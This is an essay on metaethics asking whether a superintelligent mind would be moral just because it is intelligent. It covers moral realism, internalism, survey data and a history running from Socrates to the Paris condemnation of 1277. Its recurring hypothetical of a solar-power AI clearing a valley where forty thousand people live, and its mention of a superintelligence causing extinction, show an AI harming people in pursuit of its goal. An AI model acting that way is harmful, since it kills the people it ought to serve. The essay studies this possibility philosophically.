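# Moral Realism, Motivational Internalism and the Expectation That Smarter Minds Would Be More Moral

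## The argument from intelligence to goodness, premise by premise

Metaethics is the study of the status of moral claims. When an applied ethicist concludes that it is wrong to lie to a dying relative, a metaethicist asks what kind of thing, if anything, the applied ethicist has found out, and why such conclusions so often change what people do.

Moral realism and motivational internalism, two positions in metaethics, have also figured in speculation about machines. Many early writers on superintelligence (a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task) expected it to be good because it would be intelligent. They thought a clever enough mind would find out what is right and then want to do it. Two groups recur in this history, the extropians and the singularitarians. The extropians were a transhumanist movement of the late 1980s to the 2000s, known for the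 magazine *Extropy* and its mailing list. They hoped to use technology to outgrow the limits of the human body and mind. The singularitarians worked from the 1990s to bring about superintelligence because they thought it desirable.

### Realism, internalism and externalism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. According to a realist, torturing a child for fun would still be wrong even if the torturer enjoyed it and every human being approved, much as the Earth would still be round if everyone believed it was flat. Realists can disagree about nearly everything else, including which moral claims are true. Anti-realists deny that there are any truths of this kind.

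Motivational internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something necessarily has at least some motivation to do it. Suppose Anna finds a wallet and says she ought to return it. She may sincerely judge this and still keep the money, because her rent is due and she is more motivated to pay it. But if she has no motivation at all to return the wallet, internalists say she has not really judged that she ought to.

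Motivational externalists think Anna could sincerely make the judgement and feel no motivation to act on it. Her belief about the wallet would then be like her belief that high tide is at six, which affects what she does only if she wants to go swimming. Externalists can agree that most people are motivated by their moral judgements, but they think this motivation comes from a separate desire to be decent or to avoid guilt, which a mind could lack.

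Philosophers also use "internalism" for a different thesis, that whoever judges she ought to do something thereby has a *reason* to do it. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) defines strong internalism to cover both theses, so that the person "has a reason or is motivated" to act. Dung then uses the motivational thesis, which is the right choice for this argument because someone can have a reason to act without being motivated to. A man with a lump on his neck has an excellent reason to see a doctor even if he dreads doctors and feels no inclination to go. Similarly, a machine might have every reason to spare a town but no motivation to do so. Anyone who starts from reasons must therefore add the substantial claim that a rational mind is moved by the reasons it recognises.

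### The five premises

Written out in full, the reasoning from intelligence to goodness has five steps.

1. There are moral facts (the realism premise).
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind comes to know the moral facts (the knowledge premise).
3. Knowing them motivates the mind to act on them (the motivation premise).
4. That motivation outweighs the mind's other motives (the strength premise).
5. What morality asks is good for human beings (the content premise).

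Conclusion: a superintelligence would treat human beings well.

Premises 2 to 5 are best read as conditionals, such as "if there are moral facts, a sufficiently intelligent mind comes to know them." One can then reject any one of the five premises and still accept the other four. Together, the five imply the conclusion, assuming that a superintelligence is also competent enough to do what it sets out to do.

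Published versions of the argument tend to be shorter. Dung attributes to Olle Häggström an argument from realism, internalism and the denial of moral scepticism, which cover the first three premises. The strength and content premises are easy to leave unstated, and five variations of a single example show how much the argument depends on them.

Imagine a superintelligence whose only task so far has been to generate electricity. The best site for its next solar farm is a valley where forty thousand people live, and clearing the valley would kill most of them.

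The first case drops the realism premise, so nothing is right or wrong apart from what somebody thinks or wants. The machine still has all the insight one could ask for, and would obey a moral fact if it found one. It investigates and finds that a great many people object to clearing the valley. It accurately records their objection as a fact about them, but finds no further fact about what it ought to do, so it goes on wanting electricity and clears the valley.

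Now suppose that clearing the valley really is wrong, and that any mind that knew this would refuse to do it. The machine may still not know. Its intelligence consists in prediction, planning and the choice of means, and perhaps no amount of these leads to moral knowledge. Perhaps a mind can learn that suffering is bad only by having suffered, and this one never has. More mundanely, the machine might be able to work out the truth about ethics in an afternoon but never do so, because no plan for generating electricity requires it. The knowledge premise is that an intelligent mind *does* come to know the moral facts, not just that it could.

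If the motivation premise fails, the machine fully understands that clearing the valley is wrong but has no inclination to act on that knowledge. It is the machine counterpart of the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as apparently rational and strong-willed, but utterly indifferent to the moral judgements he seems to make.

The strength premise is probably the one that people most often overlook. The machine could know that clearing the inhabited valley is wrong, and be motivated enough by this to choose an empty valley that was equally sunny. But if the inhabited valley is three per cent sunnier, and the machine wants electricity more than it wants to do right, it will clear the inhabited one anyway. Internalism allows this, because it claims only that moral judgment brings *some* motivation. People often act this way too, as when a man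 judges that he ought to visit his mother, feels some desire to go, and stays at home. As Dung points out, many internalist views treat moral motivation as defeasible, meaning that other things in the mind can defeat it. So even a complete proof of internalism would not support the strength premise.

The content premise remains. Suppose the machine knows what is right and always does it, and that the right thing to do is to create as much happiness as possible, in any kind of creature. Suppose also that the valley's sunlight could power a vast population of simulated minds, each far happier than any human. The machine then has a duty to clear the valley. Dung concedes in a footnote that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and that in that case we probably ought not to resist. Many readers will find the supposition absurd, and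 they may be right, but their confidence comes from the view that morality protects people like them. Neither moral realism nor motivational internalism implies that view or rules it out.

If a premise fails, this argument no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. The machine's builders might have given it a strong and settled concern for people, in which case the valley is safe whatever the truth in metaethics. If all five premises held, nobody would need to build in that concern, because goodness would come with intelligence.

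Doubt also adds up quickly over five premises. Someone who is 80% confident of the realism premise, and 80% confident of each later premise given the ones before it, should be only about 33% confident that all five hold (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328). Eighty per cent is generous for some of the premises, judging by how divided philosophers are.

### How philosophers divide

The best evidence on that comes from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They asked professional philosophers 100 questions, and 1,785 of the 7,685 people they approached completed the survey. Respondents could "accept" or "lean toward" a view. They could also endorse more than one answer, so the shares for a question can add up to more than 100%.

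Dung gives the figures for metaethicists, the specialists in the field. The site that hosts PhilPapers' *Survey Results* has the figures for everyone.

| Accept or lean towards | Metaethicists (Dung) | All respondents (PhilPapers) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 62.07% |
| Moral anti-realism | 25.88% | 26.12% |
| Motivational internalism | 41.18% | 41.01% |
| Motivational externalism | 44.80% | 39.33% |

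The two columns agree closely on realism and internalism but differ by about five points on externalism, which is narrowly ahead of internalism among specialists and narrowly behind it among philosophers at large. This gap deserves little weight because Dung's percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 220 to 230 metaethicists, and the survey's published list of statistically significant differences between specialists and other philosophers has no entry for metaethicists on either question.

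Realism, then, is a clear majority view. Philosophers are split on motivation, and many have no settled opinion. Only 66 respondents skipped the question about realism or said they were insufficiently familiar with it, compared with 356 for the question about motivation. Of the 1,429 who answered the motivation question, 11.69% were undecided and 6.30% thought it too unclear to answer, according to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* page. The same page compares results over time for similar departments, using a stricter count, so all the shares are lower. In that comparison, internalism fell from 34.91% in 2009 to 29.63% in 2020, while externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%.

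The people who matter for the argument from intelligence to goodness are those who hold both realism and internalism. Neither Dung's figures nor the survey's totals include the size of this group, but we can calculate its limits. Among metaethicists, 41.18% endorse internalism and 34.65% do not endorse realism. Even if everyone who does not endorse realism were an internalist, the remaining internalists, 6.53% of metaethicists, would have to be realists. So the share holding both views is between about 6.5% and, if every internalist is also a realist, 41.2%.

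This assumes that the same people answered both questions, which is nearly true of the metaethicists. Their percentages fit 149 realists out of 228 and 91 internalists out of 221, and the difference of seven people could lower the minimum overlap only to about 5.4%. The assumption is false for the whole survey, where the 1,067 realists and 586 internalists add up to fewer than the 1,785 respondents, so in principle the two groups might not overlap at all.

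If a metaethicist's opinion on realism had no bearing on her opinion about motivation, about 27% would hold both realism and internalism (65.35% of 41.18%). There is reason to expect the true figure to be lower. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely to be externalists, though he offers no number. This makes sense, because a realist takes Anna's judgement about the wallet to be a belief about how things stand independently of her. Such beliefs can ordinarily leave a person unmoved, so a realist who is also an internalist has to explain why moral beliefs never do. An anti-realist who thinks that moral judgements express feelings or commitments doesn't need this extra explanation, because on that view being moved is a large part of making the judgement.

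But the lean is probably mild. PhilPapers lists the survey answers that correlate most strongly with internalism, and none of the correlations is larger than 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. If realism and internalism were negatively correlated to that degree among metaethicists, about 22% would hold both. This estimate is rough because the correlations describe philosophers in general, but it suggests that about one in five or one in four metaethicists hold both, well above the floor of 6.5%.

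Even this minority may overstate support for the argument. Dung notes that many internalists accept only a weaker form of the view, on which moral judgements motivate people who are, for example, practically rational or psychologically normal. A superintelligence might be neither, and the survey question did not separate these internalists from those who hold the strong form. The survey also left support for the other premises largely unmeasured. It had no question about moral scepticism, which would bear on the knowledge premise, although Dung considers scepticism a minor position in current debate. It also had no question about whether moral motivation outweighs every other kind, or whether what morality requires is good for human beings.

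## From Socrates to Spinoza: whether knowing the good ensures doing it

Socrates held, in effect, that moral motivation outweighs every other kind. In several of Plato's dialogues from the early fourth century BCE, Socrates maintains that nobody does wrong willingly and that people act badly out of ignorance. This is an early form of intellectualism, the view that the will follows what the intellect judges best. It is a much stronger claim than motivational internalism. Socrates would conclude that if Anna knows returning the wallet is best, and is free to do so, she returns it.

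### The art of measurement

Socrates gives his fullest argument in Plato's *Protagoras* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), where he talks with Protagoras, a sophist who teaches virtue for money. Socrates says that most people have a low opinion of knowledge. They think a man can know what is best and still do something else, because pleasure, pain, anger, love or fear drags his knowledge about like a slave. Protagoras agrees that they are wrong, and adds that it would be a disgrace for him of all people to belittle wisdom. Socrates then asks what people can mean when they say that someone was "overcome by pleasure". His argument has six steps.

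1. People call some pleasures bad, such as heavy drinking, only because disease, poverty and other pains come later. They call surgery, hard training and military service good only because health, safety or wealth come later.
2. They cannot name any standard of good and bad other than pleasure and pain. So "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing, and so are "bad" and "painful".
3. Everyone pursues pleasure as good and avoids pain as bad, and prefers more of the first and less of the second.
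4. Now put "the good" in place of "pleasure" in the popular explanation. A man did something bad, knowing it was bad, because the good overcame him. Socrates imagines a rude questioner laughing at this. All it can mean is that the man took a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.
5. Nobody who saw the sizes correctly would make that exchange, so the man misjudged them. Pleasures and pains, like visible objects and sounds, seem larger when they are near and smaller when they are far away.
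6. The cure for a mistake about size is measurement, which is a kind of knowledge. What people call being overcome by pleasure is therefore ignorance.

Suppose a drink brings 10 units of pleasure now and an illness with 25 units of pain later. Because the pain is distant, the drinker judges it to be only 8, so he expects to come out 2 ahead and drinks. He ends up 15 worse off. Had he known that the pain would be 25, he would have left the drink alone without needing any willpower.

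The same idea can explain why people often seem to act against what they know. Plato gives no formula for the shrinkage, but suppose the apparent size of a pleasure or pain is its true size divided by its distance in hours. When the drink is one hour off and the illness just over three, they look like 10 and 8. A day earlier, with the drink 25 hours off and the illness about 27, they looked like 0.4 and 0.9. So the man resolves the night before to stay sober, changes his mind an hour before the party, and regrets it when he is ill. If his friends say he knew better, Socrates can answer that the man knew better the day before and will again the day after, but had the sizes wrong when he drank. Socrates himself says that appearances make us keep changing our minds.

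The argument needs a single scale of value. If goods came in different kinds, a person could give up something noble for something pleasant without miscalculating, and step 4 would not be absurd. Protagoras seems to sense this danger, because when Socrates first suggests that things are good in so far as they are pleasant, he thinks it safer to say that some pleasant things are not good. Socrates later tells his imaginary public that they can still take back their admission if they can say what else the good might be. They can't, though many of Plato's readers think that they themselves can. Readers also still disagree about whether Plato accepted the equation of good with pleasure or assumed it only for this argument.

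The argument also assumes that people always want the most of whatever the scale measures. The drinker may calculate that he will end up 15 worse off, but this changes what he does only if he already cares how he ends up. Plato has Socrates assert this desire as a fact about people, saying that it is not in human nature to pursue what one thinks evil in preference to the good. This makes the result weaker than it first appears. A motivational externalist could accept every step, because the knowledge motivates people only with the help of a desire they happen to share. So could Hume, who later denied that reason alone moves anyone.

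The pleasures being weighed are the agent's own. Socrates moves from them to morality with a single question, asking whether all actions that aim at a pleasant and painless life are honourable, and the company agrees that they are. He then uses this to argue that cowards are simply ignorant of what is and is not dreadful, because they fail to see that going to war is honourable, therefore good, and therefore pleasant. Protagoras nods more and more reluctantly and then stops answering. His reluctance is reasonable, since nothing in the argument shows that a tyrant who measured his own pleasures perfectly would treat his subjects any better.

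### Leontius and the corpses

Plato himself gives one of the best replies in Book IV of the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930), which most scholars date after the *Protagoras*. Socrates is again the main speaker, but he now divides the soul into parts. His example is a thirsty man who refuses to drink. Socrates says that a thing cannot act in opposite ways with the same part of itself, at the same time and toward the same object. An archer who pushes and pulls a bow at the same time does so with different hands. So the part of the man that wants the drink, which Socrates calls appetite, must differ from the part that refuses it, which he calls reason.

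He also remarks that thirst by itself is a desire for drink, not for *good* drink. This undercuts the argument of the *Protagoras*, which assumed that every desire aims at what looks best. If thirst does not aim at the good, a more accurate estimate of the good will not redirect it, and the man may need some other force to hold him back.

Socrates illustrates the conflict with a story he has heard about a man called Leontius. Walking up to Athens from the port of Piraeus, Leontius noticed some corpses lying at the place of execution. He wanted to look at them but was disgusted by the desire. He struggled for a while and covered his face. Then, overcome by the desire, he ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open, cursing his eyes and telling them to take their fill.

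Leontius's behaviour is hard to explain as a mistake of measurement. He curses his eyes even as he gives in, which is odd if, as a defender of the *Protagoras* could say, the sight seemed for a moment worth the shame. Plato takes his anger as evidence of a third part of the soul, spirit, which differs from appetite because it fights appetite. Spirit also differs from reason, since small children and animals have plenty of it before, or without, any reasoning.

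Plato thinks that spirit naturally sides with reason unless a bad upbringing corrupts it, so he prescribes a long programme of music and gymnastics for the young. He still believes that a person whose soul is in order will not embezzle a deposit of gold or betray his friends. But it is the order of the whole soul that guarantees this, and much of that order comes from training that adds nothing to a person's true beliefs.

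### Aristotle's half-concession

Aristotle's word for what happened to Leontius is *akrasia*, which W. D. Ross translates as "incontinence" and many philosophers now call weakness of will. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle reports Socrates' view that it does not exist and comments that this view "plainly contradicts the observed facts". Before the appetite comes on, the weak-willed man clearly does not think he ought to act as he later does. Aristotle contrasts him with the self-indulgent man, who has worse principles but follows them, believing that one should always pursue the pleasure at hand.

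Some of Socrates' followers proposed, as a compromise, that pleasure can defeat opinion but not knowledge. Aristotle rejects this because resisting pleasure would depend on how sure a person is, and people can be as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know.

Aristotle's own solution is to ask in what sense the man "knows". A person can have knowledge without using it, as everyone does with most of what they know at any moment. He can also know a general rule and fail to apply it, for example by knowing that dry food is good for people without registering that the food in front of him is dry. Aristotle adds the condition of people who are asleep, mad or drunk. He thinks strong passion resembles it because anger and sexual desire visibly alter the body. People in this condition may still say "I know I shouldn't", but their words are little evidence that they know it. A drunk can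 recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, beginners can string together the phrases of a science they do not yet understand, and actors can speak lines written for them.

Aristotle then describes the moment of weakness. When a man believes that everything sweet ought to be tasted, and sees that this is sweet, he tastes it at once if he is able and nothing prevents him. For Aristotle, the action follows from the two beliefs as a conclusion follows from premises. The weak man instead has a general belief that forbids tasting, along with the beliefs that everything sweet is pleasant and that this thing is sweet. If he has an appetite for sweet things, the appetite acts on the thought that this is sweet, which is active in his mind, and moves his body towards the food. He still believes the prohibition but does not apply it to the food in front of him. His appetite conflicts with the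 prohibition, but his belief that sweet things are pleasant does not.

Aristotle therefore concedes much to Socrates, admitting that the position Socrates wanted "actually seems to result". Passion overcomes the perception of the particular case, not knowledge in the full sense. A man in the grip of appetite either lacks that perception or only repeats the words without grasping them. On this reading, nobody acts against fully active and applied knowledge that this very act is wrong.

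But the two philosophers disagree about the cause of the bad choice. The *Protagoras* traces it to ignorance, while Aristotle thinks appetite causes the ignorance, and the man recovers his knowledge afterwards, much as a drunk sobers up. On Aristotle's account, instruction is therefore a poor remedy. Among the puzzles he lists before reaching his solution, he applies a proverb to the weak-willed man: if water makes a person choke, what is he to wash it down with? More argument does not help this man, because he has already accepted the right arguments and acts against them anyway.

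The concession also weakens Socrates' claim. If "really knowing" that an act is wrong requires the knowledge to be active at the moment of choice and not clouded by appetite, then whoever really knows may well do right. But a person could pass any test of moral knowledge, and explain that knowledge to others, and still do wrong. Aristotle says that knowledge has to become part of a person, and that this takes time.

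### The Stoics and Medea

The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BCE, returned to Socrates' view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Philosophy of Mind*, they denied that the soul has any irrational part and held that passions result from errors in judgement. Chrysippus, who led the school later in the third century BCE, held that passions are judgements. In his view, distress is a fresh belief that something bad is present, pleasure is a fresh belief that something good is present, and fear is an expectation of something bad.

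Eric Brown (2006), in *Stoic Psychopathology*, argues that each passion also includes a judgement about how it is appropriate to react. In his example, someone who grieves over a lost parka thinks that losing it is bad and that it is right for her heart to sink. The Stoics held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad, so they would call her grief a mistake, as they would grief for a dead relative. In their theory, passion cannot overpower judgement, because passion is itself a judgement. The theory also does not assume that pleasure is the good.

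Scholars disagree about what is wrong with these judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual account, on which emotions such as fear and envy either are false judgements or arise from them. Brown thinks this account is incomplete because of Alcibiades, the Athenian whom Cicero describes as weeping over his own vice and begging Socrates to make him virtuous. By Stoic standards, Alcibiades is right to believe that his vice is bad for him. Brown concludes that a passionate judgement need only be *weak*, meaning that the person's other beliefs do not support it well enough to make it unshakeable. Richard Sorabji, in a passage in the Gifford Archives, accepts that Alcibiades judges his situation correctly but thinks he is wrong to believe that an inner sinking is the right response.

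If Brown is right, the Stoics held that a person with any false belief knows nothing securely, because that belief can be used in argument to dislodge a true one. They said that a sage, who meets this standard for knowledge, is rarer than the phoenix, and Chrysippus did not claim to be one. On their view, whoever knows the good does it, but almost nobody knows the good. Everyone else's beliefs are true to varying degrees and can give way under pressure.

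Medea was the hard case for Socrates' view that knowing the good ensures doing it. In Euripides' tragedy, she kills her children to take revenge on her husband Jason, who has left her. Shortly before, she says she understands what evil she is about to do, but that her *thumos*, her anger, is stronger than her deliberations. Shorey says in a note to his translation of Plato that Plato would not have accepted this psychology either. *Thumos* is also Plato's word for spirit, which in the *Republic* is supposed to help reason.

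Sorabji's chapter *Seneca's Defence*, in the Gifford Archives, contrasts Medea with Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter so that the Greek fleet could sail to Troy. On the Stoic view, Agamemnon makes a mistake about value and acts on it without going against his own judgement. Medea judges correctly how bad her deed is but does not stand by that judgement. Zeno's definition of emotion as disobedience to one's own reason fits Medea but not Agamemnon, who is better described by Chrysippus' usual definition, mistaken judgement. Chrysippus also wrote as though he accepted Zeno's definition, and four centuries later the physician Galen accused him of contradicting himself.

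The Stoics explained Medea's case by saying that emotion can involve an oscillation of the mind too rapid to notice. On this account, Medea thinks that revenge is worth having, then that the killing is a terrible evil, then that revenge is worth having again, and she acts while she favours revenge. She never holds both verdicts at once, so Plato's principle about opposites gives no reason to divide her soul. But a switch nobody can notice looks exactly like steady knowledge that loses to anger. Medea's speech does fit the Stoic account, since she speaks of one side and then the other. But Sorabji points out that Agamemnon has no opposed thoughts to oscillate between, though the Stoics counted his state as emotion too.

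Posidonius, a Stoic about a century younger than Chrysippus, raised a more damaging objection. He argued that among people with the same judgements and the same weakness of soul, some reject reason and others do not. Agamemnon, for example, thought he faced a great evil when he feared that the Trojans would win, yet he asked Nestor for advice. If emotion were only judgement, it is unclear what would explain the difference.

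Chrysippus similarly wrote that grief lessens with time even though the belief that something bad has happened remains. Sorabji and Brown both think he can explain this, because the separate judgement that one ought to react weakens as the loss becomes less recent. If so, a widow can believe as firmly as ever that her loss was bad while that belief moves her less each year, so how bad she judges the loss to be does not determine how strongly she feels. Plutarch, in a text hosted by Perseus, complained that the Stoics in effect admitted an irrational element and were arguing only over its name.

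The Roman Stoic Seneca tried to reconcile the two definitions by dividing anger into stages. It starts with an involuntary jolt. Then the person judges that revenge is appropriate because of the injury. Finally, anger gets out of control and the person wants revenge whether or not it is appropriate. This last stage is much like Chrysippus's earlier comparison of emotion to running too fast to stop at will. Sorabji finds Seneca's account true to life, but it describes a different case from Medea's. Seneca's angry man abandons a judgement that was already wrong, whereas Medea seems to see quite clearly that she should not kill her children.

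### Spinoza's sun

Christian writers argued for centuries about whether the will can defy the intellect. Spinoza returns to Medea in Part IV of his *Ethics* (1677), quoting the Roman poet Ovid's line in which she sees and approves the better course but follows the worse. Unlike the Stoics, he accepts the line as an accurate description of ordinary human life, and he tries to prove that ordinary life has to be like this.

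Spinoza begins with the sun, which we imagine to be about two hundred feet away when we look at it. Once we learn its true distance, we stop believing this, but the sun still looks just as near. Socrates had expected the art of measurement to make appearances powerless, but Spinoza denies that truth has this effect. He holds that an image in the mind gives way only when a stronger image excludes it.

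His account of emotion has the same structure. Only a contrary and stronger emotion can restrain or destroy an emotion (proposition 7). True knowledge of good and evil can therefore check a passion only insofar as it is itself an emotion, not by being true (proposition 14). Spinoza thinks this knowledge is an emotion, because he identifies it with pleasure or pain that we are conscious of (proposition 8). He also holds that everyone necessarily desires what they judge to be good (proposition 19). So he accepts something very close to the motivation premise but rejects the strength premise as a description of human beings.

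The drinker shows how Spinoza differs from Plato. In the *Protagoras*, he wrongly believes that the coming pain amounts to 8. In Spinoza's version, he may know that it will be 25. But emotions towards distant things are weaker than emotions towards near ones, so his dread has a force of only 8. His desire for the drink has a force of 10, so he drinks. The 8 is now how strongly his knowledge moves him, not a mistaken estimate that he could correct.

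Spinoza's explanation is that a desire arising from true knowledge has only the person's own power behind it, while passions draw their strength from external causes, which together are far stronger than any one person. In the note to proposition 17, he adds that he is not recommending ignorance, because we need to know both what reason can do and what it cannot. In Part V, he turns to what it can do and promises to show how much more powerful the wise man is than the ignorant one. According to a passage in *From Bondage to Freedom*, a selection from the work, clear knowledge may not destroy the passions, but it can reduce them to a very small part of the mind. Greater understanding therefore brings greater self-command, by degrees.

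Spinoza argues in propositions 35 to 37 that a person with that self-command would treat others well, and he starts from what looks like pure self-interest. Each person seeks what is useful to himself. Insofar as he reasons, he finds only understanding truly useful, and the highest thing to understand is God, by which Spinoza means Nature as a whole. All human beings can share this good, since if Peter understands something, Paul can understand it too. And nothing in the world is more useful to a human being than another who lives by reason. So a rational person will want others to live by reason, and will want for them the same good that he wants for himself.

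Passions, by contrast, set people against each other. In Spinoza's example, Paul may hate Peter because Peter alone possesses something they both love. Spinoza says they quarrel because they differ, since Peter thinks of the thing as his and Paul thinks of it as lost, and not because they love the same thing. This explanation seems strained, because they both want something that only one of them can have. The argument depends on the claim that people guided by reason want only understanding, which they can share without using it up. Anyone who thinks a reasonable person might also want land, or a particular spouse, need not accept that reasonable people always agree. Spinoza anticipates the question of what would happen if the highest good were not common to all, and replies that it follows from the nature of reason that it is common. That reply will satisfy few people who don't already accept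 his account of reason.

Moral realists would welcome Spinoza's conclusion that reason leads people to be just, faithful and honourable, but his account of goodness fits poorly with their view. He defines "good" as what we certainly know to be useful to us, and says that the words "good" and "bad" refer to nothing positive in things considered by themselves. The same music, for example, is good for a melancholy person, bad for a mourner, and neither for someone who is deaf. He also says that there is no justice or injustice outside a state with laws.

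A realist could reply that there are still facts about what helps a human being and that people can get them wrong, and Spinoza would agree. These facts do not depend on anyone's opinion, but they do depend on what the being in question strives for. For Spinoza, every being strives to preserve itself, and "useful" means useful to that striving. Moral realism requires moral facts to be more independent than this.

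Spinoza holds that rational people agree because they share a nature, and he limits the benefits of that agreement to beings who share it. In a note to proposition 37, he grants that animals feel but says we may use them as we please because their nature is unlike ours. He adds that they have the same right over us, but since right depends on power and we have more power, our right is greater. By the same rule, a more powerful being whose nature was unlike ours would have the greater right over us.

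## Medieval disputes over intellect and will

For medieval Christian theologians, neither Socrates' appeal to ignorance nor Aristotle's appeal to appetite seemed to explain why Lucifer did wrong. They believed that God created all the angels good, and that Lucifer and others then chose evil. They also believed that angels have no bodies, so no appetite clouds their thinking, and that angels understand far more than any human. Bad habits or a bad upbringing could not explain Lucifer's choice either, because nobody had yet done anything wrong.

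The theologians accepted the angels' fall on faith, but whether it was possible was a philosophical question, and a theory of the will that ruled it out faced a serious problem. Tobias Hoffmann, in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy* (2020), compares the story to the thought experiments of modern philosophers. It let the theologians ask how an intellect and a will interact without other influences. Voluntarists, the opponents of intellectualism, held that the will can choose against what the intellect judges best. According to *Intellectualism and voluntarism* (2011), the two labels properly apply only to the later Middle Ages, when philosophers began to think of the will as a power distinct from both the intellect and bodily appetite.

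### Anselm's angel

Anselm of Canterbury wrote his dialogue *On the Fall of the Devil* in the 1080s, before most of Aristotle's works had reached Western Europe. He imagines God making an angel in stages. At first the angel has only a will for happiness. It wants as much happiness as it can conceive of and cannot want anything else, so it is not wicked even if it wants things it should not have. An angel with only a will for uprightness would also be unable to want anything else, and would deserve no credit for doing right. To make an angel that can be just, God has to give it both wills, so that it can limit its pursuit of happiness for the sake of justice. *Why Can't the Devil Get a Second Chance?* (2017) notes that Anselm later called these two wills "affections", and the term remained in use long after him.

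Lucifer wanted some further good that God had not yet given him. Anselm admits that he does not know what it was. The loyal angels gave up this good for the sake of justice, and God then gave it to them anyway.

The study notes in the St Anselm Institute's *Anselm Fall of the Devil* say that Lucifer fell despite knowing everything within his cognitive powers. But in Anselm's account, Lucifer did not know that God would in fact punish him, though he knew that he ought not to want what he wanted and that he would deserve punishment. Anselm needs Lucifer not to know this because an angel certain of punishment would have had a selfish reason to obey, so his obedience would not have shown whether he loved justice.

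When the student in Anselm's dialogue asks why Lucifer willed what he should not have, the teacher answers that he did so only because he willed it, and that nothing else caused him to. Lucifer has an inclination to do right but does not follow it, so he is not an amoralist. His case is a problem for the strength premise but not for the motivation premise.

### Aquinas on how an unclouded intellect can fail

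Thomas Aquinas (1224–1274) worked much more closely from Aristotle. On his account, the intellect moves the will by presenting something as a good to pursue, and the will moves the intellect by directing it to think about one thing rather than another. The will wants happiness by nature, but no ordinary good is good in every respect. A man can think of a long walk as healthy or as tiring, and while he can see it both ways, nothing compels him to take it. Once he finally judges that walking is the thing to do now, he chooses to walk.

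When human beings err, the error is usually in that last judgement. Aquinas discusses Lucifer's fall in Question 63 of his *Summa Theologiae*, translated on New Advent as *The malice of the angels with regard to sin*. He first describes an adulterer who still believes that adultery is wrong, but whom passion or habit leads to judge that this particular act is good to perform now. The adulterer resembles Aristotle's weak-willed man. Lucifer had no passions or habits of sin, so Aquinas explains his sin differently. One can also sin by choosing something good without regard for the rule that should govern it, like someone who prays but ignores the order the Church has laid down. This requires no false belief, only "absence of consideration" of what one ought to consider.

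The good that Lucifer chose was his own final happiness, which he wanted to reach by his own power and not by God's grace. Aquinas denies that Lucifer wanted to be God's equal. Lucifer knew that this was impossible, and in any case no creature wants to become a different kind of thing (a donkey does not want to be a horse), because it would cease to be itself.

In *On Evil*, Aquinas explains the failure by comparing Lucifer to a carpenter. A carpenter does nothing wrong by not always having his ruler in hand, but he goes wrong when he starts to cut without it. Similarly, Lucifer did nothing wrong by not always thinking of God's rule, and went wrong only by choosing without thinking of it. Blaming that choice on an earlier mistake would raise the question of what caused the earlier mistake. Aquinas says that we need not look for any further cause, because the freedom of the will is enough.

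This answer is surprisingly close to Anselm's. In *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy*, Hoffmann argues that all the medieval thinkers he studies accept, at least implicitly, that a failure of cognition never fully explains an evil choice, and that they converge on the idea that evil has no ultimate explanation. Hause, who reviewed the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks this goes too far. His example is John of Pouilly, a strict intellectualist who explained the bad will by negligence and seems to have thought he had explained it very well. Hause seems right about what Pouilly believed, but Pouilly's explanation may not succeed, since one can still ask why a flawless mind was negligent.

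Aquinas held that every rational creature, however superior its intellect, is by nature able to sin, and that a creature unable to sin owes this to grace. He did allow that one kind of knowledge guarantees goodness. Angels and saints who see God's essence directly cannot sin, because they see goodness itself and want everything else only in relation to it. But only God can grant this vision, so no creature can reach it through its own intelligence.

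### The Paris condemnation of 1277

Some theologians feared that an Aristotelian account of choice reduced sin to an error of judgement. People do not control what strikes them as good, so if their choices always follow their judgements, it is hard to see why they deserve blame. Henry of Ghent, who became a master of theology at Paris in 1276, granted that the intellect directs the will, but only as a servant directs his master by carrying a lamp ahead of him. The master needs the light, but he decides where to go and can send the servant away.

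On 7 March 1277 Stephen Tempier, the bishop of Paris, prohibited the teaching of 219 philosophical and theological propositions. He threatened to excommunicate anyone who taught them or listened to them and did not come forward within seven days. Henry sat on the commission of theologians that advised him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277*. Williams, in *John Duns Scotus*, counts 16 propositions about the will. The Latin text, Stephanus's *Opiniones ducentae undeviginti Sigeri de Brabantia, Boetii de Dacia aliorumque*, includes these among the errors:

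- If reason is right, the will is right too (article 130).
- Once someone has reached a conclusion about what to do, the will is no longer free, and the law punishes people only to correct their ignorance (article 158).
- The will necessarily pursues what reason firmly believes, and cannot abstain from what reason dictates (article 163).
- Sin cannot occur in the higher powers of the soul, so people sin through passion and not through will (article 165).

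If Article 165 were true, Lucifer could not have fallen, because he had no passions to lead him into sin. Article 130 comes close to the claim that a mind with true moral beliefs will want the right things. One reason Tempier gave for condemning it was that, if it were true, people would need only knowledge, and not God's grace, to will rightly. He called this the error of Pelagius, an early fifth-century monk who taught that people can be good by their own efforts. This argument will not persuade anyone who does not already accept the doctrine of grace. Tempier also condemned the view that the heavenly bodies control the will.

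Tempier identified the culprits only as "some scholars of arts". The historian Roland Hissette searched known works from the arts faculty and could match only 79 of the 219 propositions to them, with varying degrees of probability. Williams says that Aquinas, who had died three years earlier, had arguably taught article 163, but scholars disagree about whether Tempier was targeting him.

The dispute continued after the condemnation. In 1285 the Paris theologians approved a statement by Giles of Rome that there is no malice in the will without some error or ignorance in reason. Henry could accept even this by holding that the bad will causes the error. Most of the thinkers Hoffmann studies rejected what he calls "clear-eyed evildoing", in which a person does evil while fully aware that it is evil and of what he will lose by it. They agreed that a wrongdoer's thinking is flawed in some way,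 but disagreed about whether the flaw explains the bad choice.

### How far the will can refuse

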